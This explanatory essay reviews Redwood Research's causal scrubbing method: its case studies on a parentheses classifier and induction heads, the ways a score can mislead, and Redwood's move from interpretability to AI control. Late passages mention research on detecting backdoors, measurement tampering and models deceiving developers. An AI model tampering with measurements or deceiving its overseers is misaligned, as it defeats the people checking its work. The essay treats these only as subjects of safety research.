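The simplest version of the explanation omitted the network's separate check for strings starting with ")", which can never be balanced. Hypothesis 1a allowed the algorithm to replace a head's activation on a balanced string with its activation on a string such as ")(()", because both pass the count test. The network then received evidence that a balanced string was unbalanced. Ruling out these swaps cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. But the team already suspected this problem from plots of the heads' outputs. An 88% score did not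 show that anything was missing, because the two versions of the count test agree on most strings.

Hypothesis 2a explains how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, which permits more swaps and lowers the score to 88%. As a check, Redwood replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string, and the score fell only to 84%. The claim about head 0.0 is therefore partly right, but only four percentage points depend on it. For hypothesis 2b, the team wrote a formula that predicts head 0.0's output from the proportion of opening parentheses, then let the algorithm swap the unpredicted part of the output between any two strings. The score stayed the same, so the useful information is probably in the part that the formula describes.

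The score dropped most when Redwood split the horizon test into a separate check at each position. Head 2.1 has to respond if the string fails at any position, and hypothesis 3a lets the algorithm pick a different string for each position. Some positions pass the test but still carry a sign that their string is unbalanced. If 5% of the picks carried such a sign (an invented figure), the chance of drawing at least one in 40 positions would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The scrubbed network did classify most balanced strings as unbalanced, and its loss on them was 3.61.

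Part of the cause was that head 0.0 also gives some attention to earlier positions, so its output isn't purely about the rest of the string. Redwood allowed for this with an adjusted proportion,

p_adj = b × p_before + (1 − b) × p_after,

where p_before and p_after are the proportions of opening parentheses before the position and from it onwards, and b is the share of attention on the earlier part. With b = 0.2, p_before = 0.4 and p_after = 0.6, the adjusted proportion is 0.56. Using it in the horizon test raised the score from 77% to 84%.

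The adjusted test has to give the right answer too, or it couldn't explain an accurate network. Let s be the share of the string that comes before the position. If the string passes the count test, then s × p_before + (1 − s) × p_after = 0.5. Subtracting this from the adjusted proportion gives

p_adj − 0.5 = (s − b)(p_after − p_before).

Head 0.0 always gives the earlier part less attention than its share of the length, so s − b is positive. The adjusted proportion is therefore above 0.5 exactly when p_after is greater than p_before, which happens exactly when p_after is above 0.5. The two versions of the horizon test give the same result for every string with equal counts, and strings with unequal counts fail the count test anyway.

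Hypotheses 3c and 3d are more specific than 3a but scored higher, which Redwood doesn't think they deserved. Both hypotheses let the algorithm take different terms of the same activation from different strings, which diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. But if the terms can come from different strings, they can also come from the same one, and that version of the experiment is hypothesis 3a, which scored 77%. Redwood suggested letting an adversary choose among the permitted swaps, so that a hypothesis could not benefit from a lucky choice.

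The combined hypothesis recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22. That is about the sum of the losses from 2b and 3b, so the errors in the two halves added up. It is also worse than the 0.57 from always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%. The team knew of at least one omission. Head 1.1 seems to detect some horizon failures and pass them to head 2.0, but the hypothesis treats that path as irrelevant. The results support the broad account of what each head does much better than the detailed account of how it does it.

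### Case study: induction heads

The other study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, was about a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B when A appears again. The name "Dursley", for example, consists of the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". After the name has appeared once, an induction head at the next "urs" attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability of "ley".

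An attention head attends from one position to another when the *query* at the first matches the *key* at the second. It then copies information, called the *value*, from the second position. In the standard explanation, the previous-token head in the first layer adds the identity of "urs" to the position of the following "ley", where it serves as the key. The induction head's query is the current token, "urs", which matches that key. The value is the token at the matching position, "ley".

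Redwood identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head. It tested its explanations on web text, only at tokens where earlier repetitions are especially helpful for predicting the next token. The interpretation graph was the network's own graph with some edges removed, so the hypotheses were mostly about which paths matter, not what each activation means.

The baseline was different too. Instead of shuffling the outputs, Redwood ran only the induction heads on an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores are shares of that 0.053 difference. Redwood tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately and then all at once:

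| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, with a simple description of three of those heads for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
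| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard explanation recovered only 35%, and the query was its weakest part in the separate tests. The result did not surprise the team or some of the researchers who had first described induction heads. Redwood had asked those researchers to guess the score beforehand, and they were roughly right. They evidently knew that the standard explanation was a simplification, and the test measured how large a simplification it was.

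In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the standard explanation, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%. Modest errors in each part can therefore compound into a poor explanation of the whole.

The first refinement accounts for the other heads in the first layer. Most of them attend partly to the current token, so the first layer alters each token in a predictable way before it reaches the induction heads. Redwood kept the average effect of this attention but took the attention pattern from the unrelated text, so the induction heads could not benefit from how attention varied with context.

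The second allows for longer matches. At the second "Dursley", both " D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone.

Some of the remaining loss came from first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the word "Democratic", one of these heads attends to all earlier occurrences of "Democratic". In the first layer, every copy of a token carries the same information, so the head's output is almost the same as if it had attended only to the current token. But when the attention pattern comes from an unrelated text, the head no longer attends to the copies, and its output changes.

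In hypothesis 3, Redwood stopped scrubbing three of these heads and the previous-token head, which raised the score to 91%. The team was not satisfied, because leaving the heads intact avoids explaining them. For hypothesis 4, it split the three heads' output into two parts: what they would output if they attended only to the current token, and the difference between that and their actual output. Replacing that difference with the one computed from the unrelated text hardly affected the queries. The overall score fell to 86%, partly because the previous-token head was scrubbed again, but the hypothesis now described what the three heads do.

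The final refinement concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". Redwood used a short list of such cases to classify positions as typical or atypical, and let the algorithm swap attention patterns only between positions of the same type. This brought the score to 89%, although Redwood considered the list crude and clearly incomplete.

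The scores are useful for comparing explanations of the same behaviour on the same data with the same baseline. Both studies used them that way, and the comparisons helped the team find details that its first explanations had left out. The 89% here and the 72% for parentheses are for different behaviours, so they don't mean that Redwood understood induction better. With a shuffled baseline of, say, 5.0, even ablating the induction heads completely would score (5.0 − 0.213) / (5.0 − 0.160), or 99%, because the rest of the model predicts most tokens well without them.

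### Path patching and causal abstraction

The induction study's method is close to path patching, in which researchers replace the information that travels from one component to another along a chosen path and leave all other paths alone. Path patching also takes its replacements from other inputs, so it avoids the main problems with mean ablation. Researchers using path patching choose the paths and inputs, usually to find out which connections matter. In causal scrubbing, they commit to an explanation and the algorithm derives the swaps from it, including swaps on the paths that are supposed to matter. Causal scrubbing can't supply the explanation it tests, but tools that look for the components that matter, such as the automated search method ACDC, can suggest one.

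Both methods belong to causal abstraction, a wider theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the theory's use on neural networks to proposals by Beckers and Halpern in 2019, which Geiger and others developed over the next three years. The Stanford method also swaps activations between inputs, but it makes the corresponding change in the simple model and checks whether the two models' outputs still match. Causal scrubbing uses the simple model only to decide which swaps to make, then measures how well the network performs. It also gives each path its own copy of the network's parts, which the Stanford method does not. As a result, each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes causal scrubbing, path patching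 and ablation in the same mathematical language, so researchers can work out exactly where the methods give different results.

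## What a causal scrubbing score cannot show

Causal scrubbing gives an explanation of a neural network a single percentage score. A wrong explanation can still score 100%. Lower scores are hard to interpret because they also depend on the data, the baseline and how detailed the explanation is.

### Errors that cancel out

Loss recovered uses the average loss over many inputs, so improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes the losses to 0.0 and 0.4. The average is still 0.2, so the explanation scores 100%, even though scrubbing changed the network's output on both inputs.

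Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. They wrote small programs, made up wrong explanations of them, and checked whether causal scrubbing would detect the errors. In their simplest example, the input is two bits and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ. The program always outputs the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. Causal scrubbing may therefore replace the first bit with a random one.

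| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Loss before scrubbing | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, which the researchers count as 100% recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because the program does no better than the shuffled baseline, so the formula divides zero by zero.

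Their other example avoids this problem. The program should add up three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The hypothesis is that the final number doesn't matter. When the algorithm replaces a 1 with a −1, the program's total falls by 2 and is exactly right. When it replaces a −1 with a 1, the error grows to 4. Each happens a quarter of the time, and the other half of the swaps change nothing, so the average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an average error of 6, so the hypothesis scores (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

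The perfect score depends on measuring plain errors. With squared errors, the program's loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss 6. But the baseline would also rise, to about 55.5, so the wrong hypothesis would still score 96%.

Cancellation can occur only when the network makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve on perfect answers. Redwood's parentheses classifier had a loss of only 0.0003, so almost no cancellation was possible, but much more is possible in a language model predicting web text.

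Causal scrubbing worked well when the program being studied made no mistakes. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that adds four digits from left to right, and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of addition. The hypothesis that swapped the first two digits had a loss of about zero, like the correct one, because the swap doesn't change any intermediate total. The other hypotheses had higher losses the more steps they got wrong.

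Suppose the input is (4, 9, 6, 1) and the hypothesis is that the program starts adding from the right. The first step should then give 6 + 1 = 7, so the algorithm may replace that step's result with the one from (2, 3, 5, 2), whose last two digits add up to 7. But the program starts from the left, so the substituted result is 5 instead of 13, and the final answer is wrong.

### Comparing inputs, outputs and worst cases

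The simplest remedy is to compare losses input by input. In the example with the extra 2, scrubbing changes the average error from 2 to 1 on inputs that end in 1, and from 2 to 3 on inputs that end in −1. Researchers at Redwood told Scheurer's team that they had also started looking at individual inputs. Effects could still cancel within one input if different random swaps pushed its loss in opposite directions.

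Several readers wanted to compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original network's, without using the correct answers. One gave the example of a network that computes sin(x), tested on data where the correct answer is always 0. If the scrubbed network computed cos(x) instead, it would have the same average squared error, and the explanation being tested would score 100%.

Redwood Research preferred the average loss because it didn't want to explain noise. By the stricter standard, even a network with random weights would need a full explanation of its outputs, although it does nothing interesting. A critic answered that something with no net effect on one data set may matter on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule could be harmless in testing but ruin the network's answers elsewhere. This objection is serious if explanations are meant to predict how a model will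 behave in new situations, which was one of Redwood's reasons for wanting them.

Comparing outputs doesn't catch every omission either. In a reply to the reader with the sine example, Redwood described a network with three components that compute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x). Their outputs add up to sin(x), so an explanation that includes only the first component reproduces every output exactly but omits the other two.

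Buck Shlegeris suggested looking for the permitted swaps that make a hypothesis look worst. In the two-bit example, the hypothesis permits swapping 00 with 10, and 01 with 11. An adversary could choose to make only the first swap, which affects the two inputs that the program gets right. The average loss on those two inputs would rise to 0.5 while the loss on the other two stayed at 1, for an overall loss of 0.75 instead of 0.5. One of Scheurer's co-authors agreed that this would expose their main examples, but thought that a worst case might be less informative about *how* wrong a hypothesis is.

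### Explanations that make the network look better

Scrubbing can also raise performance. Redwood Research describes a model that is asked to guess an unpredictable bit and can answer "I don't know" for zero points. On easy questions, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses on easy questions, where it averages half a point, and declines to answer hard ones. With equal numbers of both, it averages 0.25 points.

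Now suppose someone falsely claims that the model answers every hard question correctly. For a hard question whose answer is 1, the algorithm may now substitute any input for which the hypothesis also gives 1. Half of those are hard questions, which the model declines, and half are easy questions on which it guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore gets hard questions right half the time and never gets one wrong, for an average of 5 points. Its average on easy questions drops to a quarter of a point, and its overall average is about 2.6, ten times the original model's.

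On the usual scale, this would be a score of about 270%, which should make anyone suspicious. Such a gain is more dangerous when it offsets a loss from another mistake in the same explanation, because the total then looks believable.

Milder versions of this occur in real networks. A model may have a useful rule of thumb and a separate component that suppresses it where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule does apply, the suppressor only hurts performance, so an explanation that ignores the suppressor makes the rule look more effective than it is. The explanation can then leave out other parts that help performance and still recover the full loss.

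As a safeguard, Redwood again proposed an adversary who adds detail to a hypothesis and checks whether the result changes much. Here, the adversary would point out that the model treats easy and hard questions differently. The algorithm could then replace hard questions only with other hard questions, and the extra points would disappear. Redwood had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the same network differently. The Alignment Research Center had also worked on this problem without success. Redwood guessed that no efficient test could reject every false explanation.

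### Different routes to the same answer

Scheurer and colleagues also tested a program that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and checks whether 1/*a* is smaller than 1/*b*. The hypothesis was that the program checks whether *a* is larger than *b*. The two checks always give the same answer for the numbers from 1 to 9, and the hypothesis had a loss of zero, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

The hypothesis describes which answers the program gives without claiming that the program uses no division, so it isn't exactly false. But a reader could easily take it as an account of the method. A commenter also noticed that the two checks can give different answers outside the test data. If *a* is 2 and *b* is −1, then *a* is larger than *b*, but 1/*a* isn't smaller than 1/*b*. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that "an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible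 with it".

They gave sorting as another example, since "this part sorts a list" fits many algorithms. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing can tell two sorting algorithms apart if the hypothesis describes their intermediate steps. Merge sort begins by sorting each half of the list separately, while quicksort picks one number and collects everything smaller than it. Suppose a network uses quicksort and always picks the first number. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, one part of the network holds 1 and 2. Someone who thinks the network uses merge sort might claim that this part holds the sorted first half, 1 and 3. Causal scrubbing could then replace the part's activation with its activation on 1, 3, 2, 4, which has the same sorted first half. Nothing in that list is smaller than 1, so the part would be empty and the network's output would be missing 1 and 2.

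Scheurer's team accepted this and said they only meant that people easily overlook the distinction when one algorithm seems obvious. But the score gives researchers no reason to make a hypothesis more detailed, and adding detail usually lowers it. Redwood's parentheses hypotheses, for example, fell from 93% to 72% as they became more specific. Redwood deliberately chose not to make the score favor specific hypotheses, and had only a rough idea of how to do so. A detailed account that scores 80% may therefore represent more understanding than a vague one that scores 95%, and the percentages alone don't show which account is more detailed.

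### The data and the baseline

Redwood Research conceded from the start that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If the word "invoice" and attachments always appear in the same messages, the method can't tell a component that detects one from a component that detects the other. Contrast-consistent search had similar difficulty separating truth from the beliefs of well-informed people.

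The data may also contain too few inputs to test a claim. Redwood's example is a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. If a hypothesis allows swaps only between texts with that property, the algorithm can only replace the text with itself, so the hypothesis can't fail the test.

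A continuous feature causes much the same trouble, because the algorithm swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values. Redwood recognised that it was inconsistent to be so strict about which swaps to allow while still accepting explanations that lost some performance.

The choice of baseline can change a score even more. Redwood scored its parentheses hypotheses on a scale where shuffled outputs count as zero. On that scale, a constant guess of 26% for "balanced" would score 87%, although it ignores the parentheses. The table shows how three of the hypotheses score if the constant guess counts as zero instead.

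| Hypothesis | Loss | Score against shuffled outputs | Score against a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b. What three attention heads carry | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 2b. As 1b, with how two of them get the count | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 4. The full explanation | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Switching between the two baselines does not change the order of the scores, but nobody can judge whether 72% is a good score without knowing which baseline counts as zero. Neither baseline is simply correct, since a scrubbed network that does worse than the constant guess because it is overconfident may still contain a lot of information about the right answer.

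### What counts as a good score

In 2023, a few months after causal scrubbing appeared, one of its authors, apparently Shlegeris, commented on Redwood Research's original post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. If an explanation scored 20% or 50%, he couldn't tell whether it was basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. He thought the existing explanations might be good enough for alignment work, or might be too incomplete to be of any use.

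He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to construct inputs that make it fail, or tell which of two mechanisms produced a particular answer. They could still use the causal scrubbing score while searching for an explanation, then test the finished explanation on such a task. Similarly, developers train language models to predict text but judge them by the quality of what they write.

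If explanations with causal scrubbing scores above 80% reliably helped people find failures and those with scores below 60% didn't, the score would have a practical meaning, at least for that kind of task. Researchers would also have some evidence for a threshold. They might need a different threshold for each use, since finding one failure takes less understanding than ruling all of them out.

### A weak test or weak explanations

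Cancellation and the example with the hard questions are failures of the test, because it passes wrong explanations. They limit how much anyone should trust a high score, but they aren't evidence that networks are hard to explain. By contrast, when the standard account of induction heads scored 35%, the test may have worked properly and shown that an explanation many researchers accepted was incomplete.

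Most of the known loopholes raise scores, so they can't easily explain why the published scores were low. Causal scrubbing also doesn't give every explanation a low score. According to a reply under the original post, researchers have used it on many very small models with decent success, and an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) held up quite well.

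In a comment on the work of Scheurer and colleagues, Shlegeris described causal scrubbing as a way to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, making all the permitted swaps shouldn't change the average result. A false hypothesis can also make a true prediction, so passing is weak evidence for the hypothesis, while failing is much stronger evidence against it. He wished Redwood had presented the method this way instead of as a test of explanations.

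Shlegeris's argument does not fully answer another researcher's worry that the method set the bar too high. A low score counts against the formal hypothesis, but the informal idea behind it may still be sound, because something can be lost when a researcher writes the idea down as a graph. The researcher has to decide, for example, whether several irrelevant components should receive the same random input or different ones, which the original idea may not specify. Redwood had this kind of problem when it tried to explain the separate position checks in the parentheses network, and its scores changed by several points when it divided the same activation differently.

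Even when an explanation really is weak, a low score doesn't show why. The researchers may have missed a few details, as Redwood did when it first overlooked longer matches in the induction study. They may have divided the network into the wrong parts. Or the network may have no explanation simple enough for a person to understand. Only the last would be a reason to give up on interpretability.

### How later researchers judge explanations

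*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) combines the views of 29 researchers, including two who helped develop causal scrubbing. It presents reverse engineering as dividing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails, researchers have to improve either the description or the way they divided the network.

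The division into parts is especially questionable in Redwood's case studies, whose hypotheses mostly assigned functions to whole attention heads. Sharkey and colleagues report that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, and that a single head can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders to find better parts. Causal scrubbing could still test a hypothesis about those parts, since it accepts any division that leaves the network's output unchanged.

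The review defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as monitoring a system for signs of dangerous behaviour or changing what it does. This is close to the standard proposed in the 2023 comment and more demanding than a high causal scrubbing score, which covers only the inputs in one data set. To test the methods, the review discusses benchmarks and "model organisms", networks that researchers study closely, as biologists study fruit flies. Scheurer's programs with known workings served a similar purpose on a small scale.

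Practical tasks are also an imperfect test of an explanation, because success may not depend on the explanation. For example, a linear probe can flag harmful requests without anybody knowing how the model recognises them. To show that the explanation helped, researchers would have to compare it with simpler methods that use the same data. Even then, no set of current tasks can fully represent the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which a model behaves well until its circumstances change.

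Some researchers also want to treat explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternative hypotheses. One reason is that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Comparing hypotheses would have helped with the two-bit program. The true hypothesis, that the program outputs the first bit, and the false one both leave the loss at 0.5, so testing both would have shown that the score couldn't distinguish them.

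## Why Redwood stopped its mechanistic interpretability work

Redwood published causal scrubbing, a method for testing interpretability explanations, in December 2022. By March 2023, it was already moving away from mechanistic interpretability. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt explained why in a 2025 conversation on Redwood's podcast. Explanations they had believed scored badly, and Greenblatt's study of small models found many minor rules instead of a clear mechanism. In December 2022, Shlegeris began to doubt that interpretability was the best route to any particular goal. In 2023, simple methods kept beating complicated ones.

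They were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and much of the work they described was never published. Some of their account can be checked against what Redwood and its critics wrote at the time.

### What Redwood hoped for

Redwood took up interpretability in late 2021, after Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic shared unpublished work on how small transformers make their predictions. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center thought it was a reasonable direction. Shlegeris also thought the work suited him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers that a poor reason, since this skill mattered much less than he expected.

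The aim was to understand models well enough that developers could check whether one was plotting against them and, if so, either refuse to deploy it or change its goals. That takes a nearly complete explanation of the model, because the plotting could happen in an unexplained part.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Redwood's best-known result in the field came from Rowan Wang and his collaborators in 2022, after Shlegeris had urged Wang to find the biggest circuit anyone had found. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main steps are:

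1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. A last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

The rest of the circuit was less tidy. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over. Some heads made the right name less likely. Researchers later found that one of these, head 7 in layer 10, generally lowers the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. It does this in all kinds of text, so nobody could have worked out its function from sentences about Mary and John alone.

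The circuit explains why, on average, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one in sentences of this form, but it explains less about any single answer. The model may favour "John" because the name is more common than "Mary". If John is the right answer in half the test sentences and Mary in the other half, this bias cancels out in the average but still affects individual predictions. Shlegeris thinks the work helped the field, if only by showing that circuits would not be as neat as people hoped.

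### Scores that looked worse than expected

According to Shlegeris, Redwood used causal scrubbing to test various explanations that researchers had offered over the years, and the unimpressive results shook the team.

The team's 2022 writing sounds calmer. Redwood Research announced that the method had given it a refined understanding of induction, and the team said it was not surprised by the standard account's 35% score. Both versions could be accurate, since the team may have expected one simplified account to do badly and still have been dismayed when others did too. But most of those other scores are not public, and people who have left a field may remember their doubts as stronger than they were.

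Shlegeris later gave a simpler reason for losing interest in causal scrubbing. He had come to believe that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model or was likely to, so a way of measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important.

### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word should be "is" or "was". He chose this behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of the models' loss, whereas most interpretability researchers choose behaviours that look easy to explain.

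He rewrote each model's prediction as a sum of terms. First-order terms are the effects of individual words, second-order terms are adjustments for pairs of words, and so on. Suppose "yesterday" and "died" each add 1.5 points in favour of "was", but the second clue adds little once the model has the first. A second-order term of −0.8 for the pair would then bring the total to 2.2. (These numbers are invented.)

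Greenblatt read a lot of web text to find out what the terms were doing, and found many heuristics. For instance, one term might give a word more weight if it was capitalised, while another partly cancelled that effect. He could list many of these rules, but he found no simple way to write them all down, and no way to reproduce the model's behaviour except by training another model.

The calculations also became unmanageable. A passage of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. The team spent a lot of time on software to handle the higher-order terms. Greenblatt made some progress by switching to specially built models that were easier to break into terms, but this made the results less relevant to ordinary models.

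He concluded that researchers often find part of a mechanism and mistake it for the whole. If they strengthen one component and the model's answer changes as predicted, they have shown that the component contributes, but not how much. Many other small mechanisms may together matter more.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that this is a general feature of neural networks. A protein is a useful unit in biology because its parts are attached and so interact far more with each other than with anything else in the cell. They know of nothing in a transformer that holds a group of activations together in this way. If they are right, any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic will leave a lot out. This would count against every method of explaining a whole network, including untried ones. But their view is a conjecture from experience with small models, and Greenblatt allows that training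 might still produce a structure people can understand.

### The rethink of December 2022

In December 2022, Redwood was running a training programme in which 30 to 50 junior researchers worked on interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris questioned whether the work was worth so much of Redwood's effort, and he grew more sceptical as he thought about what it means to understand a model. Greenblatt recalls that Redwood's leaders had become much more pessimistic even before the programme started, so Redwood was expanding the work while they were losing confidence in it.

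Redwood's researchers tried to list the problems that developers could solve only by looking inside a model. For most of these problems, they found an easier route, or at least a sensible first project that did not require an explanation a person could understand. They also felt that the published research had led them to overestimate how much the field understood, though Ryan Greenblatt says they may have read it too carelessly.

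### When simple methods won

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for tasks where access to a model's activations should give an advantage over studying its behaviour. One was detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) at runtime. The team started with complicated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and took too long to discover that simple ones worked better.

Another was measurement tampering, where an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are supposed to measure, much like the thief's picture in front of the vault camera. Redwood built a benchmark for detecting it, and again the simplest methods worked best. Greenblatt still likes the idea but thinks he should have accepted simpler test settings. The models of the time were also too weak for some of what he wanted to test. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", which cited the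 benchmark, pursued a similar idea in simpler settings and got far more attention.

Unlike the scrubbing scores, these comparisons measured how useful a method was in practice. Later in 2023, Redwood turned to AI control.

### Which reasons came early enough

By March 2023, outside critics writing about Redwood understood that it was leaving circuit research and did not plan to continue it for more than another six months. The measurement tampering results came too late to have caused that decision. AI control also came too late, so it had not already proved better than interpretability when Redwood decided to leave. The low scores, Greenblatt's study and the December rethink all came early enough to have contributed, and some of the work on backdoors may have too.

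*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, written by an outsider in August 2023, similarly argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it, and guesses that Redwood had stopped for this reason. Two years later, Shlegeris gave an account of the rethink that fits this guess, so he probably didn't invent that reason in hindsight.

Money problems may also have contributed. Redwood never received the $6.6 million promised by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. By March 2023, Redwood had lost about ten people over several rounds of layoffs and departures, including two of the people who wrote the causal scrubbing report. It is unclear whether this affected Redwood's choice of research.

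### What the critics said, and how Redwood answered

The critics welcomed Redwood's willingness to drop work that was going badly, since many laboratories stick with poor agendas. But they objected that Redwood had twice hired for an agenda before testing it properly, then let people go when the agenda changed. They blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine learning researchers, and estimated that 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone on expanding projects too early. They singled out the interpretability training programme, where they had heard that many projects failed because they lacked supervision.

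Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said he shared many of the critics' concerns but disagreed with important parts of their critique. He agreed that Redwood produced too little research, and blamed much of this on its organisation and management. He expected most of Redwood's value to come from doing more with its money in future. Redwood considered causal scrubbing a more significant result than the indirect-object circuit, which had impressed the critics most. A researcher at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defended the training programmes, saying they were her group's largest single source of staff.

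The critics' complaint that Redwood expanded the work too early is consistent with its decision to stop. If Redwood had first tested the agenda with three people for three months, it might have developed the same doubts with far less disruption.

### How good the evidence was

Some of the critics' reviewers had seen Redwood's unpublished research and thought it was generally weaker than the published work. Shlegeris, by contrast, thinks Greenblatt's unpublished study gave him a better understanding of language models than most interpretability researchers have. Nobody outside Redwood can settle this without the results. Greenblatt says larger models are mostly no easier to explain than small ones, but are easier in some respects, so his findings may not fully carry over to larger models.

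Both men blame themselves for part of the failure. Greenblatt thinks they made many of their mistakes because they weren't very good researchers yet. They developed elaborate methods when they could have tested simple claims, and they were slow to give up on things that didn't work. Shlegeris wishes they had behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting what they saw. He now thinks they should not have done interpretability at all, because Redwood's strength was working out what a company with limited time and resources could do about AI risk.

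If the team's inexperience caused much of the failure, the failure is weaker evidence against interpretability, but it is still a good reason for that team to work on something else.

Temperament may also have mattered. Shlegeris says that some researchers look for something positive to publish, whereas Redwood kept returning to its original goal of explaining "is" and "was", which it couldn't achieve. Other researchers might have published the ten clearest heuristics and considered the project a success.

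### How much of a model needs explaining

In December 2023, the two Redwood researchers debated the value of the field with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. They disagreed mostly about how complete an explanation has to be (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*).

The Redwood side estimated that replacing an induction head in a language model with a program that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what the head contributes. Nanda's best example was the head that suppresses repeated words, for which researchers could account for 77% of the effect on ordinary text, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

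Greenblatt thought that an explanation of a large model might need to recover about 99% of the model's improvement in loss over a simple baseline. Even a crude language model gets most of the way to a good one's loss, because much of the loss depends on grammar and common phrases. Suppose guessing words by their overall frequency gives a loss of 7.0, a strong model has a loss of 2.0, and the previous generation had 2.1. An explanation that recovers 98% of the improvement, (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0), predicts text only as well as the older model. It might contain nothing about the abilities that make the new model dangerous. These losses are invented, but Greenblatt roughly estimated that the real gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was also around 2%.

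Nanda found this argument compelling but didn't accept its conclusion. He thought GPT-4 was probably much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could study those places without explaining everything else. He also suspected that some of the missing performance came from clumsy ablations that disturb the network. Redwood's side replied that the explanation being tested might simply be wrong.

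They agreed more about proving that a model is safe. Nanda was pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to rule out deception, which he thought might require 99.9% coverage. The Redwood side argued that even a complete explanation might not be enough, since a huge program can have parts that each look harmless but deceive people in combination. They doubted that interpretability would ever lower their odds of deception by more than a factor of ten. For someone who starts at a probability of 20%, a tenfold reduction in the odds gives about 2.4%, which would be very valuable but well short of proof.

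The Redwood side and Nanda disagreed about which tools to use for finding deception. Someone suggested watching for features related to deception or murder when a model answers an innocent question. The Redwood side thought a probe would do this better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, but he would trust a feature found by a sparse autoencoder somewhat more.

### What later work has added

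In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Lucius Bushnaq argued that the features sparse autoencoders find might be features of the data rather than of the model's computation. He imagined a model that draws animals by setting fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might find a "giraffe" feature, even though the part of the model that draws uses only the fifty variables.

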